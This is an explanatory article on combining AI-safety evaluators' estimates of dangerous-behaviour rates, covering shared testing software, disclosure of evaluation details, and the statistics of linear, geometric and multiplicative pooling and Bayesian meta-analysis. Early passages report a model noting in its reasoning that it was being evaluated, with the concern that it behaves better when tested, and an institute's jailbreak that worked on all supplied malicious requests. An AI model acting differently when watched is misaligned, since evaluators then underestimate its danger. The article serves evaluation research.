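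AISI's open-source testing platform, Inspect, is the clearest example of shared software. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. METR moved to it from its own platform, Vivaria, and then, according to OpenAI's playbook, retested models on it. A common platform produces a shared error only if a flaw or default setting changes the results, as output handling and length limits did in the institutes' pilot exercise. Testing the same model on both platforms, with the same tasks, shows how large such an effect is.

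For its tests of GPT-6 Astra, AISI used an internal version of Inspect Petri, in which other AI models simulate the results of the agent's actions. Astra sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. A second evaluator using the same simulator could give the model the same clues.

A record of what the evaluators share won't reveal errors that come from the model itself. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at a higher one. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every evaluator's estimate of how often it behaves dangerously may be too low, even if the evaluators share nothing.

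Evaluators also increasingly share OpenAI's own software. The company asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent, and sends them guidance on elicitation. Both steps should reduce the risk of underestimating a model, but they also mean that evaluators will share some tools by default. In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked on all of them and used Codex to build software that strengthened the attack.

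Shared staff are harder to document. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, and its team included people from both METR and SecureBio. That is evidence of a common view about good reporting, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote attacks or graded outputs for both organisations.

### Confirming a test or using another method

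The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) offers a useful way to sort outside work before pooling. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop AI models. It distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's own tests, from what it calls robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply methods of their own. (Outsiders may also lend a developer expertise or extra hands for its internal tests, which improves the developer's estimate without producing a second one.)

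A confirmatory assessor may rerun the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring. The fresh outputs add some evidence about how the model responds to those prompts, but any fault in the prompts or the judge remains. Other confirmatory assessors review the design of the tests, or the reasoning that leads from the results to a safety claim, without running any tests themselves. For instance, when OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to review its experiments on malicious retraining because few other organisations could repeat them. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure. Such a review can justify trusting the developer's estimate more, or correcting it, but it should not be pooled as another posterior.

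Evaluators can add much independent evidence about the rate only if their methods are independent. The Forum notes that confidence in a model's safety grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. This is because different prompts, software and judges are unlikely to fail in the same way. But tests labelled "robustness" may not provide separate evidence. The Forum suggests giving adversarial testers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste effort, and teams that start from the same list may search in similar places.

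Independent methods also make it harder to ensure that evaluators measure the same rate, since they may choose different attempt budgets or definitions of a hit. The best arrangement for pooling is for evaluators to agree beforehand on the six features that determine the rate, then each write their own prompts, generate their own outputs, and use their own software and judge.

### What evaluators disclose

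Counting outside evaluators is much easier than finding out what they share. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". Readers can tell whether that diversity extends to prompts, judges and briefings only if the evaluators disclose which ones they used.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook asks for six things:

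- the claim that the evaluation is meant to support
- the content of the tasks
- the system under test, including its settings, tools, surrounding software and safeguards
- the budget of attempts, text, time and money
- the elicitation methods
- the checks for problems such as refusals, cheating and tasks the model had already seen

If two evaluators followed this list in full, a reader could work out most of the overlap in their software, settings and elicitation methods. The list doesn't include who or what the judge was, although elsewhere in the playbook OpenAI asks for the scoring method in reports that compare models. The reader would probably notice if both evaluators had used the same well-known test set, but might not learn which prompts they shared or whether the developer had supplied them, because OpenAI asks only for enough detail to understand what a test measures. Nothing on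 the list would show that one evaluator had graded the other's outputs, that they had employed the same people or that both had seen the developer's results before starting.

OpenAI wrote the list to help readers interpret individual reports, and it does that well. To reconstruct overlap, readers would need a few more lines in each report stating where the prompts came from, who generated the outputs, which judge graded them, who did the work and what developer material those people had seen. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misaligned behaviour, which many of the rates that someone might want to pool measure.

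Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than the length of the list. OpenAI's sample contract terms treat outputs from unreleased models and the agreement's own terms as confidential, so an evaluator might need permission to publish the identifiers of the outputs it graded. A regulator or another trusted body could hold the full record and publish only the amount of overlap.

Developers' own reports have often left out more basic details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19.

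### An overlap table for five evaluators

In the invented example, five evaluators each report no hits in 300 attempts. Suppose each made one attempt per prompt, and their lists produce this table.

| Evaluator | Outputs | Prompts | Software and judge | People and briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the developer's team | 300 of its own | Developer's 300 | Developer's software, AI judge J | Wrote the briefing |
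| B, a government institute | The same 300 as A | Developer's 300 | Outputs from A's software, own human graders | Read the briefing |
| C, a second institute | 300 fresh | Developer's 300 | Open-source platform, AI judge J | Read the briefing |
| D, a non-profit | 300 fresh | 300 of its own | Same platform as C, AI judge J | No briefing; prompt writer trained at C |
| E, a security company | 300 fresh | 300 of its own | Own software, own human graders | Unknown |

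The five reports add up to 1,500 graded attempts but only 1,200 different outputs, because B graded A's outputs again. They cover 900 different prompts, because A, B and C all used the developer's set. A, C and D all depend on judge J, so if J fails to recognise some kind of dangerous answer, all three will miss it.

B adds no outputs, but its human graders read the same 300 answers, so their grades are a direct check on J's. If the humans also find no hits, J missed none in that batch, but the comparison doesn't show whether J would detect a hit.

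E's evidence looks the most separate from the rest, but it may be less separate than it looks if E's staff read the developer's briefing or built the developer's earlier results into their prior. Whoever combines the reports should ask E about both before choosing a formula.

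## Choosing a formula for combining the estimates

Once the evaluators have established that they estimated the same rate, and what they share, the next step is to combine their posteriors into one. The three most common formulas for doing this can give very different answers from the same posteriors. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) derive each formula from a set of requirements and conclude that the choice of formula depends partly on whether the people reporting used the same evidence or each had their own.

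### The three pools

Suppose K evaluators report posteriors q₁(θ), …, q_K(θ). Give each evaluator a weight w of zero or more, with the weights summing to one. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, give versions of the pools for continuous quantities such as rates. In their simplest form, with ∝ meaning "proportional to", they are:

- Linear pool: q(θ) = w₁q₁(θ) + … + w_K q_K(θ)
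- Geometric pool: q(θ) ∝ q₁(θ)^w₁ × … × q_K(θ)^w_K
- Multiplicative pool: q(θ) ∝ q₁(θ) × … × q_K(θ)

The geometric and multiplicative pools differ only in their exponents, which sum to one in the geometric pool and to K in the multiplicative pool.

With Beta posteriors, the geometric and multiplicative pools can both be worked out by hand. The geometric pool is a Beta distribution whose parameters are the weighted averages of the evaluators' parameters. For K evaluators, each parameter of the multiplicative pool is the sum of the evaluators' corresponding parameters, minus K − 1. The linear pool of different Beta distributions is a mixture, which may have several peaks.

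Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give a small example that follows the coin-tossing cases in Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling*. One evaluator sees a model fail 12 of 20 tasks, and another sees it fail 18 of 20. Both start from a flat prior. Counting each failure as a hit, their posteriors are Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 59%, and Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 86%. With equal weights, the pools are:

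| Pool | Result | Data that would give this posterior | Mean rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Half Beta(13, 9), half Beta(19, 3) | None | 73% | 42% to 96% |
| Geometric | Beta(16, 6) | 15 failures in 20 tasks | 73% | 53% to 89% |
| Multiplicative | Beta(31, 11) | 30 failures in 40 tasks | 74% | 60% to 86% |

The multiplicative pool adds the two samples together. This is correct if the evaluators share a rate and ran 40 separate tasks. (If they do share a rate, a split at least as uneven as 12 and 18 would happen only about 6% of the time, so it would be worth checking their setups again.)

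The geometric pool averages the samples. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that if two people share a prior, and one sees k hits in m attempts while the other sees l hits in n attempts, their estimates pool to the posterior from (k + l)/2 hits in (m + n)/2 attempts. If the samples don't overlap, the geometric pool therefore reflects the right proportion of hits but only half the evidence, or a fifth of it with five evaluators.

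The geometric pool is most useful when evaluators have the same data but different priors. Suppose two evaluators grade the same 300 outputs and find no hits. One starts from the flat prior and the other from Beta(10, 10), so their posteriors are Beta(1, 301) and Beta(10, 310). The geometric pool is Beta(5.5, 305.5), which is the result of updating a compromise prior of Beta(5.5, 5.5) on 300 misses, so the pool counts each output once. If evaluators of the same outputs report different numbers of hits, their judges must disagree, and someone should look at the disputed outputs before using any formula.

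In the 20-task example, the linear pool has peaks near 60% and 90% and a dip near 75%. If both evaluators are estimating the same rate, the dip is in the wrong place, because 75% is the share of failures in all 40 tasks. The linear pool is correct when only one of the reports applies and nobody knows which. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the answer is yes with probability 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. Similarly, a regulator might have one report on a model with strict safeguards and another on the same model with looser ones, and not know which version the developer will release. Each report's weight should then be the probability that the developer releases the version it covers.

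A different formula applies when each report covers part of the model's use. Suppose half the tasks the model is given in use will be like the first evaluator's and half like the second's. The overall rate is then (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. Its mean is 73%, as in the linear pool, but its standard deviation is about 6 percentage points, compared with 16 for the linear pool. The linear pool describes a rate that is near either 60% or 90%, whereas the overall rate here is probably between them.

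### Evidence that everyone sees and evidence that one evaluator sees

New evidence may arrive while the evaluators are preparing their reports. They can update on it individually before someone pools the results, or that person can pool first and update the pooled distribution. External Bayesianity is the requirement that both routes give the same answer when every evaluator sees the same new evidence. Individualized Bayesianity is the corresponding requirement for evidence that only one evaluator sees. (Dietrich and List call it "individualwise".)

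The 20-task example shows which pools meet which requirement. Suppose ten further runs produce five failures.

| Pool | Pool, then update | Both evaluators update, then pool | Only the second evaluator updates, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mixture with mean 58% | Mixture with mean 66% | Mixture with mean 67% |
| Geometric | Beta(21, 11) | Beta(21, 11) | Beta(18.5, 8.5) |
| Multiplicative | Beta(36, 16) | Beta(41, 21) | Beta(36, 16) |

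The geometric pool is externally Bayesian. When every evaluator multiplies their posterior by the same likelihood L, the pool gains the factor L^(w₁ + … + w_K), which equals L because the weights sum to one. The multiplicative pool gains L^K, so in the table it counts the ten shared runs twice. When only the second evaluator sees the runs, the multiplicative pool correctly counts them once, while the geometric pool counts them as half as many runs.

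The linear pool meets neither requirement. Updating the pooled estimate on the ten runs raises the first evaluator's weight from 50% to 92%, because five failures in ten fit that evaluator's report much better than the other's. If both evaluators update before pooling, their weights stay equal. Dietrich and List point out that when the timing of information affects the group's opinion, someone who controls the information can influence that opinion by choosing when to disclose it. A developer holding these ten results could shift the linear pool's estimate by 8 percentage points this way.

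External Bayesianity is an argument for the geometric pool in particular because, under two conditions, the only externally Bayesian formulas are geometric pools with weights summing to one. Koliander and colleagues state this theorem for densities that are positive everywhere, which is the first condition. The second is that, apart from rescaling, the pooled density at each rate depends only on the evaluators' densities at that same rate. The pooled odds between a rate of 1% and a rate of 2%, for example, may depend only on what the evaluators reported about those two rates.

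Without the second condition, the weights could vary with the reports. Dietrich and List note that external Bayesianity permits this even if the formula must return any opinion that everyone shares. They consider the extra conditions that exclude varying weights technical and not obviously compelling. Someone who rejects those conditions can accept external Bayesianity without using fixed weights.

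Dietrich and List prove that when evidence is private, only multiplicative pools meet the individualized requirement. These pools may include a fixed extra factor to adjust for the prior.

*A Theory Of Bayesian Groups* (Dietrich, 2016) proves that no single formula meets both requirements when the evidence changes probabilities without simply ruling possibilities out. Counts of hits and misses are evidence of this kind, since they exclude no rate strictly between 0 and 1.

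The example shows why the requirements conflict. If both evaluators see the same ten runs, they end up with Beta(18, 14) and Beta(24, 8). If each privately sees a separate batch of ten runs with five failures, they end up with exactly the same posteriors. The correct answer counts ten new runs in one case and twenty in the other, but a formula that uses only the posteriors has to give the same answer in both. Someone must therefore find out which case it is from a record of what the evaluators shared. (When some evaluators share evidence and others do not, Dietrich and List say that neither pool is justified and a more complicated rule is needed.)

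### Counting a common prior once

The multiplicative pool has so far needed no adjustment because the evaluators started from flat priors, which have no effect on the product. Any other shared prior is included in every posterior, so multiplying K posteriors counts it K times.

Suppose four evaluators each report the same Beta(1, 19) prior. Multiplying their reports gives Beta(1, 73), which lowers the mean from 5% to 1.4% and the 95% upper bound from 14.6% to 4.0%, although nobody has tested the model. Each of the three surplus copies of the prior has the same effect as 18 tests in which the model doesn't behave dangerously.

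The correction is to divide the surplus copies out. If q₀ is the common prior, Koliander and colleagues' version of the multiplicative pool is

q(θ) ∝ q₀(θ)^(1 − K) × q₁(θ) × … × q_K(θ).

For a Beta(a₀, b₀) prior and Beta(aᵢ, bᵢ) posteriors, this gives

Beta(a₁ + … + a_K − (K − 1)a₀, b₁ + … + b_K − (K − 1)b₀).

Pooling the reports of the four evaluators with no data now gives Beta(1, 19), the prior they started with. If each then makes 100 separate attempts without a hit, each reports Beta(1, 119), and the corrected pool is Beta(1, 419), which is the prior plus 400 misses. Without the correction, the pool would be Beta(1, 473).

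Counting the same prior more than once can also make a model look more dangerous than the evidence suggests. If five evaluators start from Beta(10, 10) and each sees no hits in 300 separate attempts, multiplying their posteriors gives Beta(46, 1546), with a mean of 2.9%. Counting the prior only once gives Beta(10, 1510), with a mean of 0.7%.

The same formula corrects the overcounting in the earlier example, where five evaluators all built the developer's 1,000 attempts into their priors. Dividing out four copies of that prior, Beta(1, 1001), gives Beta(1, 2501), which matches the 2,500 attempts actually made. This works only if the evaluators disclose that their priors include the developer's results.

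If the evaluators' priors differ, whoever combines the reports can divide each posterior by its own prior, multiply the results, and then apply one prior for the whole group. Dietrich and List suggest the geometric pool of the individual priors as a reasonable group prior. Dividing a Beta posterior by its prior recovers the evaluator's counts of hits and misses, because updating added those counts to the prior's parameters. An evaluator who publishes both a Beta posterior and its prior has therefore also published the counts, and a decision-maker could add up the counts from separate attempts and apply their own prior.

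The geometric pool doesn't need this correction. The four reports of Beta(1, 19) pool to Beta(1, 19), since the weights on the four copies of the prior sum to one.

### Matching the formula to how the reports arose

To choose a formula, Tammet and colleagues started with processes that could produce two reports and an outcome. For each process, they worked out the correct way to combine the reports, checked the answer by simulation, and measured how much worse the other formulas did. Most of their tests used single probabilities for a yes-or-no question rather than whole distributions for a rate, but the reasons for choosing one formula over another are much the same.

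To measure the loss, they imagined a gambler who bets at even odds in each round, dividing all their money between yes and no according to the pooled probability. They measured growth in bits, where one bit means the money doubles. The table gives the average growth lost per round compared with a gambler who knows the correct probability.

| How the two reports arose | Correct formula | Loss with linear pool | Loss with geometric pool | Loss with multiplicative pool |
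|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each describes one of two equally likely cases | Linear pool | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Each uses separate evidence, with a prior of 50% | Multiplicative pool | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| As above, but both sources are overconfident | Geometric pool | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Each gives the chance that one of two independent attempts succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 |

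As an example of the second row, suppose two evaluators each report 80%, based on separate evidence and a prior of 50%. The correct combined probability is 94%, but the linear and geometric pools both give 80%. A gambler who uses the linear pool loses 0.089 bits per round, and so after 100 rounds has about 1/478 as much money as the best-informed gambler.

That gambler still makes money because the average contains much of the information in the reports. But the gambler who wrongly multiplies when each report describes one of two alternative cases loses money on average, and would do better to ignore the reports and bet equally on yes and no.

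The overconfident sources in the third row report log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) twice as large as their evidence justifies. A source with evidence for odds of 4 to 1 therefore reports 16 to 1. The geometric pool halves each report's log-odds before adding them, which exactly cancels the exaggeration. The geometric pool can therefore be the correct formula even when the evidence is entirely separate, but only if every source doubles its log-odds.

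None of the three pools gives the answer to the question in the last row. This question can arise when one attack succeeds on 30% of requests, another succeeds on 80%, and an attacker can try both. If the first attack works only on requests where the second also works, at least one succeeds on 80% of requests. If the attacks succeed independently, the figure is 86%, and if their successes overlap as little as possible, it is 100%. All three pools give less than 80%.

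Counting the prior more than once also reduced growth. When the prior was 30% rather than 50%, multiplying the estimates without the correction lowered it by 0.056 bits per round, out of a possible 0.358.

A single exponent could not fully correct for partly shared evidence, because the right adjustment depended on the observations in each round. Tammet and colleagues applied the same exponent to both reports and looked for the best value. It was 1 when the evidence was separate, 1/2 when it was identical, and 0.6 when each source had one shared and one private observation. In that last case, the gambler still lost 0.044 bits per round with the best exponent.

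When two sources report on a yes-or-no question, the three pools always fall on the same side of 50%, so a decision-maker who acts whenever the probability exceeds 50% would make the same decision with any of them. At other thresholds, the choice of pool can change the decision. In one case from a test where reviewing an answer cost a fifth as much as releasing a faulty one, the avoidable expense with a mismatched pool was 0.182 per round, compared with a minimum of 0.165. Decisions about dangerous behaviour are likely to use thresholds far from 50%, such as the earlier rule that allowed at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit.

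These simulations show which formula to use once the process is known, but not how to identify the process from the reports. Tammet and colleagues leave that to be worked out in each application.

### The cases for averaging and for multiplying

People may choose a pooling method for practical reasons as well as for accuracy. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) assesses methods against both kinds of goal. Averaging has considerable practical advantages.

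Linear pooling is easy to carry out. The pooled probability that the rate exceeds 0.5% is the average of the evaluators' probabilities that it does, so they can take part without publishing their whole posteriors. Dietrich and List describe a theorem showing that, when there are more than two possibilities, only linear pools base each pooled probability solely on the evaluators' probabilities for the same event and also preserve any opinion they all share. Adding or removing other questions therefore cannot change the pooled answer to one question. These are advantages if the aim is to represent each evaluator fairly.

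Averaging the evaluators' distributions in a linear pool also offers some protection against a faulty test. Suppose one evaluator finds 15 dangerous answers in 300 attempts, while another finds none in 3,000 because its judge fails to recognise them. With equal weights, the linear pool gives a 50% probability that the rate is above 1%. The geometric pool gives only about 1%, because it multiplies the densities and the second evaluator's is very low at high rates. Koliander and colleagues report a similar trade-off in systems that track several moving objects with multiple sensors, where geometric pools are more sensitive to missed detections and linear pools to false alarms.

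But this protection comes from treating the reports as alternatives, which makes sense only if one of the tests is probably broken. The 50% is then a guess about which test that is. Regrading some of the second evaluator's outputs could answer that question, and would be much better than keeping the guess.

When both tests are sound, averaging the evaluators' estimates loses some of what they know together. Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate this with two people who each see one of two coin tosses. One sees the first land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Together they know that the sequence is heads then tails, but with the priors in the example, averaging their posteriors gives that sequence a probability of only one third. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, note more generally that when people share a prior, linear pooling (weighted averaging)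 cannot match what a Bayesian would conclude from learning their opinions, under standard assumptions and except in trivial cases.

Baccelli and Stewart show that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling can match the result of Bayesian updating on the reported opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that this works when people report probabilities for whole sequences of coin tosses, but object that anyone who reports all of those probabilities has usually revealed their data anyway. When people report distributions for the rate, as evaluators do, geometric pooling only averages their samples.

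Multiplying avoids that loss. In the earlier example of five evaluators with separate outputs and no hits, the model passes under the multiplicative pool but fails under the linear and geometric pools, which both return the posterior that each evaluator already had. More generally, Dietrich and List argue that when people reach the same opinion from different private evidence, the group should be more confident than any one of them. Averaging cannot produce this added confidence when everyone reports the same distribution.

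Multiplying the evaluators' posteriors is correct only when their evidence is separate, and the posteriors alone aren't enough to establish that. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, says that giving every source full weight, as multiplication does, assumes the sources are independent and may make the result overconfident. Weights that sum to one, as in a geometric pool, implicitly assume that the sources are as redundant as possible, so the result tends to be too cautious. A decision-maker who multiplies without checking for overlap could therefore approve a model because the same evidence was counted more than once, whereas a geometric pool would more often lead to unnecessary further testing.

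Repeated pooling can create overlap where there was none. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, two people each toss a coin, pool their posteriors by multiplication, then toss and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails twice. Together they have seen one head in four tosses, but their final distribution is what two heads in six tosses would give, because the second pooling counts the first two tosses again. The same could happen if evaluators read each other's first reports and updated on them before issuing second ones.

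Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend the geometric pool for repeated use because it keeps the proportion of heads correct, although it understates the number of tosses. The prior correction can do better if each round is recorded. It treats the distribution after the first pooling as the common prior for the second and divides out the extra copy, which gives one head in four tosses.

### Which formula to use

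| Situation | Formula | What the evaluators need to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Only one report applies, and nobody knows which | Linear pool, weighted by the probability that each applies | Their posteriors and a description of each setup |
| The model's use will include each evaluator's kind of prompt | Weighted average of the rates themselves | Their posteriors and a description of their prompts |
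| Same outputs and same hits, with different priors | Geometric pool, with weights summing to one | Identifiers for the outputs, and the grades |
| Separate outputs, with a flat prior | Multiplicative pool | Evidence that the outputs and other sources of error are separate |
| Separate outputs, with another common prior | Multiplicative pool, with K − 1 copies of the prior divided out | The same evidence, plus the prior |
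| Separate outputs, with different priors | Divide each posterior by its own prior, multiply the results, then apply one prior | The same evidence, plus each prior |
| An attacker can try several methods | Chance that at least one method works | Results for each prompt |
| Some evidence is shared and some is separate | None of the three pools without a further correction | A full record of the overlap |

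## Treating each posterior as an observation

The geometric and multiplicative pools require all evaluators to be estimating the same rate, so they do not suit evaluators whose rates are related but not identical, such as those who worked in different languages. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (Blomstedt, Mesquita and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for this case. Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, usually starts from each study's best estimate and standard error. The proposed rule starts from each study's whole posterior and treats it as an uncertain observation.

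### The overall parameter and each evaluator's own rate

The model has three levels:

- φ, the overall parameter, describes the population of rates that different evaluators' setups would produce. It can be one number or several, such as an average and a spread.
- θᵢ is evaluator i's own rate, the one it would find with unlimited attempts in its own setup.
- qᵢ(θᵢ) is the posterior that evaluator i reports for θᵢ.

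The analyst who combines the reports also supplies a prior p(φ) and a distribution p(θᵢ | φ) for how evaluators' rates vary. The evaluators need not have thought about φ.

The model assumes that the evaluators' rates are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the evaluators would not change the analyst's expectations. This is the condition stated earlier, that nobody could have predicted which evaluator's rate would be higher. By de Finetti's theorem, if the sequence of evaluators could continue indefinitely and remain exchangeable, the analyst can treat their rates as independent draws from one distribution with an unknown parameter φ.

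### Deriving the update

Suppose for a moment that each evaluator knew its own rate exactly. Bayes' rule would then give

p(φ | θ₁, …, θ_K) ∝ p(φ) × p(θ₁ | φ) × … × p(θ_K | φ).

In practice the analyst has only qᵢ, which spreads probability over many values of θᵢ. Blomstedt and colleagues' rule replaces each p(θᵢ | φ) with its average over that report:

mᵢ(φ) = ∫ p(θᵢ | φ) qᵢ(θᵢ) dθᵢ

p*(φ) ∝ p(φ) × m₁(φ) × … × m_K(φ).

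The factor mᵢ(φ) is large for values of φ that make evaluator i's reported rates likely. If the evaluator is certain of its rate, mᵢ(φ) equals p(θᵢ | φ), and the rule becomes ordinary Bayesian updating. If the report is flat over every possible rate, mᵢ(φ) is the same for all φ, and the report leaves the distribution over φ unchanged.

This derivation assumes independence in two places. Multiplying the terms p(θᵢ | φ) assumes that the evaluators' rates are independent given φ. This assumption fails if two evaluators use the same unusual prompts, because the prompts would shift both rates in the same direction. Averaging each term separately over its own report assumes that the evaluators' errors about their own rates are also independent. This assumption fails if the evaluators share a judge that misses half the hits, even if each evaluator wrote its own prompts.

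Astronomers use a similar product to combine measurements of many stars. Hogg, Myers and Bovy (2010), in *Inferring the eccentricity distribution*, showed how to estimate the distribution of orbit shapes from posteriors that other teams calculated. They say the independence assumption will be "at least weakly violated in any real survey", because different observations share hardware and calibration.

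### A yes-or-no example

Blomstedt and colleagues illustrate the rule with a case in which each θᵢ is either 0 or 1. In terms of evaluations, suppose ten evaluators each ask whether any jailbreak works on the version of the model they were given. Then θᵢ is 1 if a jailbreak works on evaluator i's version, and φ is the share of versions on which one works. The prior for φ is Beta(2, 2), which has a mean of 50%.

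If all ten were certain of their answers and r of them answered yes, the result would be Beta(2 + r, 12 − r). An evaluator who reports only a probability x of yes contributes

m(φ) = xφ + (1 − x)(1 − φ).

For x = 80%, this is 0.2 + 0.6φ. One such report turns the prior into a mixture of 80% Beta(3, 2), the posterior after a definite yes, and 20% Beta(2, 3), the posterior after a definite no. The mean rises from 50% to 56%.

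With ten identical reports, the means are:

| Probability of yes in each of the ten reports | Mean of φ after the update |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 86% |

Eight certain yeses and two certain noes would give Beta(10, 4), with a mean of 71%. The estimate in the row for 80% is higher because the rule treats each report of 80% as evidence that is four times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. Suppose evaluators could report only 80% or 20%. If jailbreaks worked on 80% of versions, then under the rule about 68% of reports would be 80% and the rest would be 20%. Ten reports of 80% in a row therefore point to a share of versions nearer 100%.

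That reasoning is sound if each evaluator started at 50% and moved to 80% because of its own tests. If all ten started at 80% and ran no tests, the same reports contain no evidence from testing, yet the rule still moves the mean to 82%.

### Three evaluators on the log-odds scale

Rates are usually easier to model as log-odds, because a normal distribution can cover every log-odds value but would run past 0 and 1 on the rate scale. Let the log-odds of the evaluators' rates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, so that φ consists of μ and τ. Suppose three evaluators, in an invented case, report normal posteriors for their own log-odds:

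| Evaluator | Mean log-odds, yᵢ | Standard deviation, σᵢ | Equivalent rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.60 | 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| B | −3.89 | 0.4 | 2.0% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| C | −2.94 | 0.5 | 5.0% | 1.9% to 12% |

Averaging one normal distribution over another gives a third, so each factor mᵢ is a normal density for yᵢ with mean μ and variance σᵢ² + τ². If τ is known and the prior for μ is flat, the result for μ is also normal. Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, gives its mean and standard deviation:

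wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

mean = (w₁y₁ + … + w_K y_K)/(w₁ + … + w_K)

standard deviation = 1/√(w₁ + … + w_K).

For the three reports, the answer depends heavily on τ:

| Spread between evaluators, τ | Typical rate | 95% interval | A's share of the weight | C's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (common rate) | 1.7% | 1.1% to 2.5% | 52% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.9% | 40% | 27% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.6% to 6.7% | 36% | 31% |

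(The typical rate is μ converted back to a rate. Half of all setups would have a higher rate and half a lower one. The average rate is a little higher than this.)

As τ grows, A's greater precision matters less, because even a perfect measurement of A's rate would leave the rates in the other setups uncertain. A fourth evaluator's rate is even more uncertain. With τ = 0.5, it has a 95% probability of lying between 0.6% and 6.3%.

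The analyst doesn't know τ, so they give it a prior too and average the results over its plausible values. With so few evaluators, the choice of prior matters. For comparisons of treatments on the log-odds scale, Röver mentions a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, which puts 95% of the probability on values below 0.98. He also reports that half of the meta-analyses in a large library of medical reviews combined three studies or fewer. The usual non-Bayesian methods estimated τ as exactly zero in 57% of that library's meta-analyses. A zero estimate from so few studies is poor evidence that they share a common effect, but the analysis then assumes that they do.

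The medical default may also be too narrow for AI evaluations. In the joint exercise on hacking puzzles, one model's success rates on the two puzzle sets differed by 2.8 in log-odds. If τ were 0.5, two setups would hardly ever differ that much.

### Revising each evaluator's own estimate

The same model can improve the estimate of a single evaluator's rate. Let p*₋ᵢ(φ) be the updated distribution for φ calculated from every report except evaluator i's. The revised posterior is

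qᵢ*(θᵢ) ∝ qᵢ(θᵢ) × ∫ p(θᵢ | φ) p*₋ᵢ(φ) dφ.

The integral is a prediction of evaluator i's rate based on the other evaluators' reports, and the formula uses it the way Bayes' rule uses a prior.

When τ = 0.5, the reports from A and B alone imply that evaluator C's rate is around 1.4%, and probably between 0.4% and 4.8%. C's own report is centred on 5%, with an interval from 1.9% to 12%. Combining the two gives 3.1%, with an interval from 1.5% to 6.6%. A's estimate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, and B's stays at 2.0%. C's estimate moves furthest because its report was the least precise and the furthest from the others. Statisticians call this movement towards the average shrinkage. It disappears as τ grows, and the estimates converge as τ approaches zero.

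Blomstedt and colleagues tested the revision on 12 simulated time series of ten data points each, for which they knew the true parameters. The revised posteriors concentrated more closely around the true values than the originals did. Standard random-effects meta-analysis (which allows the studies' true values to differ) gave a reasonable overall average, but many of its estimates for individual series were biased. Assuming a common value for all 12 series gave the worst overall average, which was badly biased and far too confident.

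They then applied the rule to tuberculosis outbreaks in Estonia, London, the Netherlands and the San Francisco Bay area. Very different transmission rates fit the London and Dutch data almost equally well when each dataset was analysed alone, and the revised posteriors were much better defined. Nobody knows the true rates in those outbreaks, so the team repeated the exercise with simulated outbreaks. The revised estimates again narrowed, but the simulated studies had started from priors centred on the true values. The exercise therefore shows that the method can share information between studies, but it is weak evidence that the resulting estimates will be accurate when the priors are wrong.

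Shrinkage is only as reliable as the assumption that the evaluators' rates are exchangeable. If C worked in Korean and nobody knew beforehand whether the model's safeguards would be weaker in that language, 3.1% is a better estimate of C's rate than 5%. But if C found more jailbreaks because it employed better attackers, the analyst had reason to expect a higher rate, and shrinking C's figure would understate what a skilled attacker could do.

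### Why the order of the reports makes no difference

Suppose the analyst receives evaluator 1's report first. The update gives

p₁(φ) = c₁ × m₁(φ) × p(φ),

where c₁ is the constant that makes the total probability one. The analyst then uses p₁ as the prior for evaluator 2's report:

p₁₂(φ) = c₂ × m₂(φ) × p₁(φ) = c₁c₂ × m₁(φ) × m₂(φ) × p(φ).

Taking the reports in the opposite order gives

p₂₁(φ) = d₁d₂ × m₂(φ) × m₁(φ) × p(φ),

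with constants d₁ and d₂. Multiplication gives the same product in either order, so p₁₂ and p₂₁ are proportional to each other. Both have a total probability of one, so they are equal. The proof extends to any number of reports, because swapping neighbours repeatedly can turn any order into any other.

The analyst assumes independence at the second update, multiplying a distribution that already includes the first report by m₂(φ), which comes from the second report alone. That factor is correct only if someone who knew φ would learn nothing about the second report from the first, but the algebra works either way.

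### When the estimate settles on one value

Blomstedt and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, p*(φ) concentrates on a single value as the number of evaluators grows. The simplest version of the theorem covers a discrete φ.

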